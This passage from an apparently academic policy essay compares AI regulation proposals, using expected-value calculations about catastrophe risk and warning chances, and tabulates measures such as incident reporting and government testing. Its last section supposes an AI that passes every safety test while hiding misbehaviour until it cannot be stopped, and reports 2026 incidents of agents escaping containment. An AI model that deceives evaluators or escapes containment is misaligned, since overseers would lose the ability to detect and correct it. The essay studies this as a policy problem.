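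Winter and Bullock think governments should spend an "almost unlimited" amount on such preparation, because even a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost many times over. Whether it would depends on how much the measure would help. A 5% chance of cutting *p* by a tenth is worth about 0.1 if *p* is 10.06%, or 1% of the value of building AI safely. If *p* is 0.12%, it is worth only 0.0012. If safe AI is worth tens of trillions of dollars, either amount could pay for a large staff, but neither justifies an almost unlimited budget.

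Winter and Bullock's plan differs from Koh and Sanguanmoo's sandbox mainly in what happens if no clear evidence arrives. The sandbox requires the firm to stop at the limit until the regulator learns enough to move the limit, while Winter and Bullock would let the firm carry on until the government learns enough to intervene. They defend this partly with the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually done more good than harm. But although their plan keeps the option to regulate, the option not to build disappears once someone has built. A government that waits for trouble is also exposed to weak optimism, because officials, like companies, would be reassured by quiet years.

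The two proposals can still work together, because Koh and Sanguanmoo's limit is only as good as the regulator's information, and most of Winter and Bullock's measures would improve that information.

### Measures that all four positions could accept

A measure acceptable to all four positions must be useful even if the risk is negligible, as Narayanan and Kapoor ask, and must not make the worst case worse. Suppose a reporting rule costs 0.01, prevents ordinary harm worth 0.02 and cuts *p* by between zero and a fiftieth. Its net benefit is at least 0.01 at every probability of catastrophe. A government acting on a best estimate or following maxmin would adopt it, and maximality would require it. Nobody would need to estimate *p*.

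Several of Winter and Bullock's measures could plausibly meet this standard:

| Measure | Benefit if the risk of catastrophe is negligible | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Officials learn about ordinary failures sooner | Paperwork grows and slows companies down |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees can report ordinary dangers | Employees leak trade secrets |
| Technical staff | Governments regulate everyday AI products better | Officials intervene too readily |
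| Security against theft | Foreign governments steal less | Compliance costs exceed the benefit |
| Government testing | Testers find flaws that criminals could exploit | Passing a weak test creates false confidence |

Testing is the hardest case because of weak optimism. It would be safer if officials published how often each test misses known dangers and didn't treat a pass as permission to build. Winter and Bullock leave out broader emergency powers because a government could abuse them. A hard limit on development would also fail the common standard, since it could cause large losses if the risk is negligible.

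### Fast progress and harm without warning

Deferring heavier rules works only if a warning comes in time. Let *w* be the chance that, if advanced AI is dangerous, the government gets a warning and stops it. Ignoring false alarms, the expected value of going ahead while watching for warnings is

10(1 − *p*) − 190*p*(1 − *w*).

When *p* is 10.06%, this is better than never building if *w*, the chance of a warning, is above 53%. When *p* is 20%, *w* has to be above 79%. When *p* is 1.7%, going ahead is better even with no chance of a warning. People who disagree about *p* can therefore all support building up government expertise but disagree about whether that is enough to let companies continue.

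For the government to stop a catastrophe, a warning has to appear and officials have to act on it quickly enough. If the chances of these are 90% and 70%, *w* is 63%, which is enough at the 10.06% estimate but not at the 20% estimate. Hiring and reporting rules mainly raise the chance that officials act in time. If faster AI progress cut that chance to 35%, *w* would be about 32%, too low at either estimate. Winter and Bullock suggest rules that take effect automatically when a specified event occurs, which would save some of the time officials now need to agree on a response.

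Preparation can't help if no warning appears. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite computer scientists who expect safety tests of sufficiently capable AI agents to be either dangerous or uninformative. A system that behaved well until nobody could stop it would pass every test and would not trigger any rule based on incidents.

According to LawAI (2026), the institute where Winter and Bullock work, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents within a few weeks in the summer of 2026. These incidents show that AI systems can misbehave visibly before they cause a catastrophe, but they are weak evidence about systems capable enough to hide their misbehavior. A rule for such systems would have to depend on what they can do, so that it takes effect before they do any harm.
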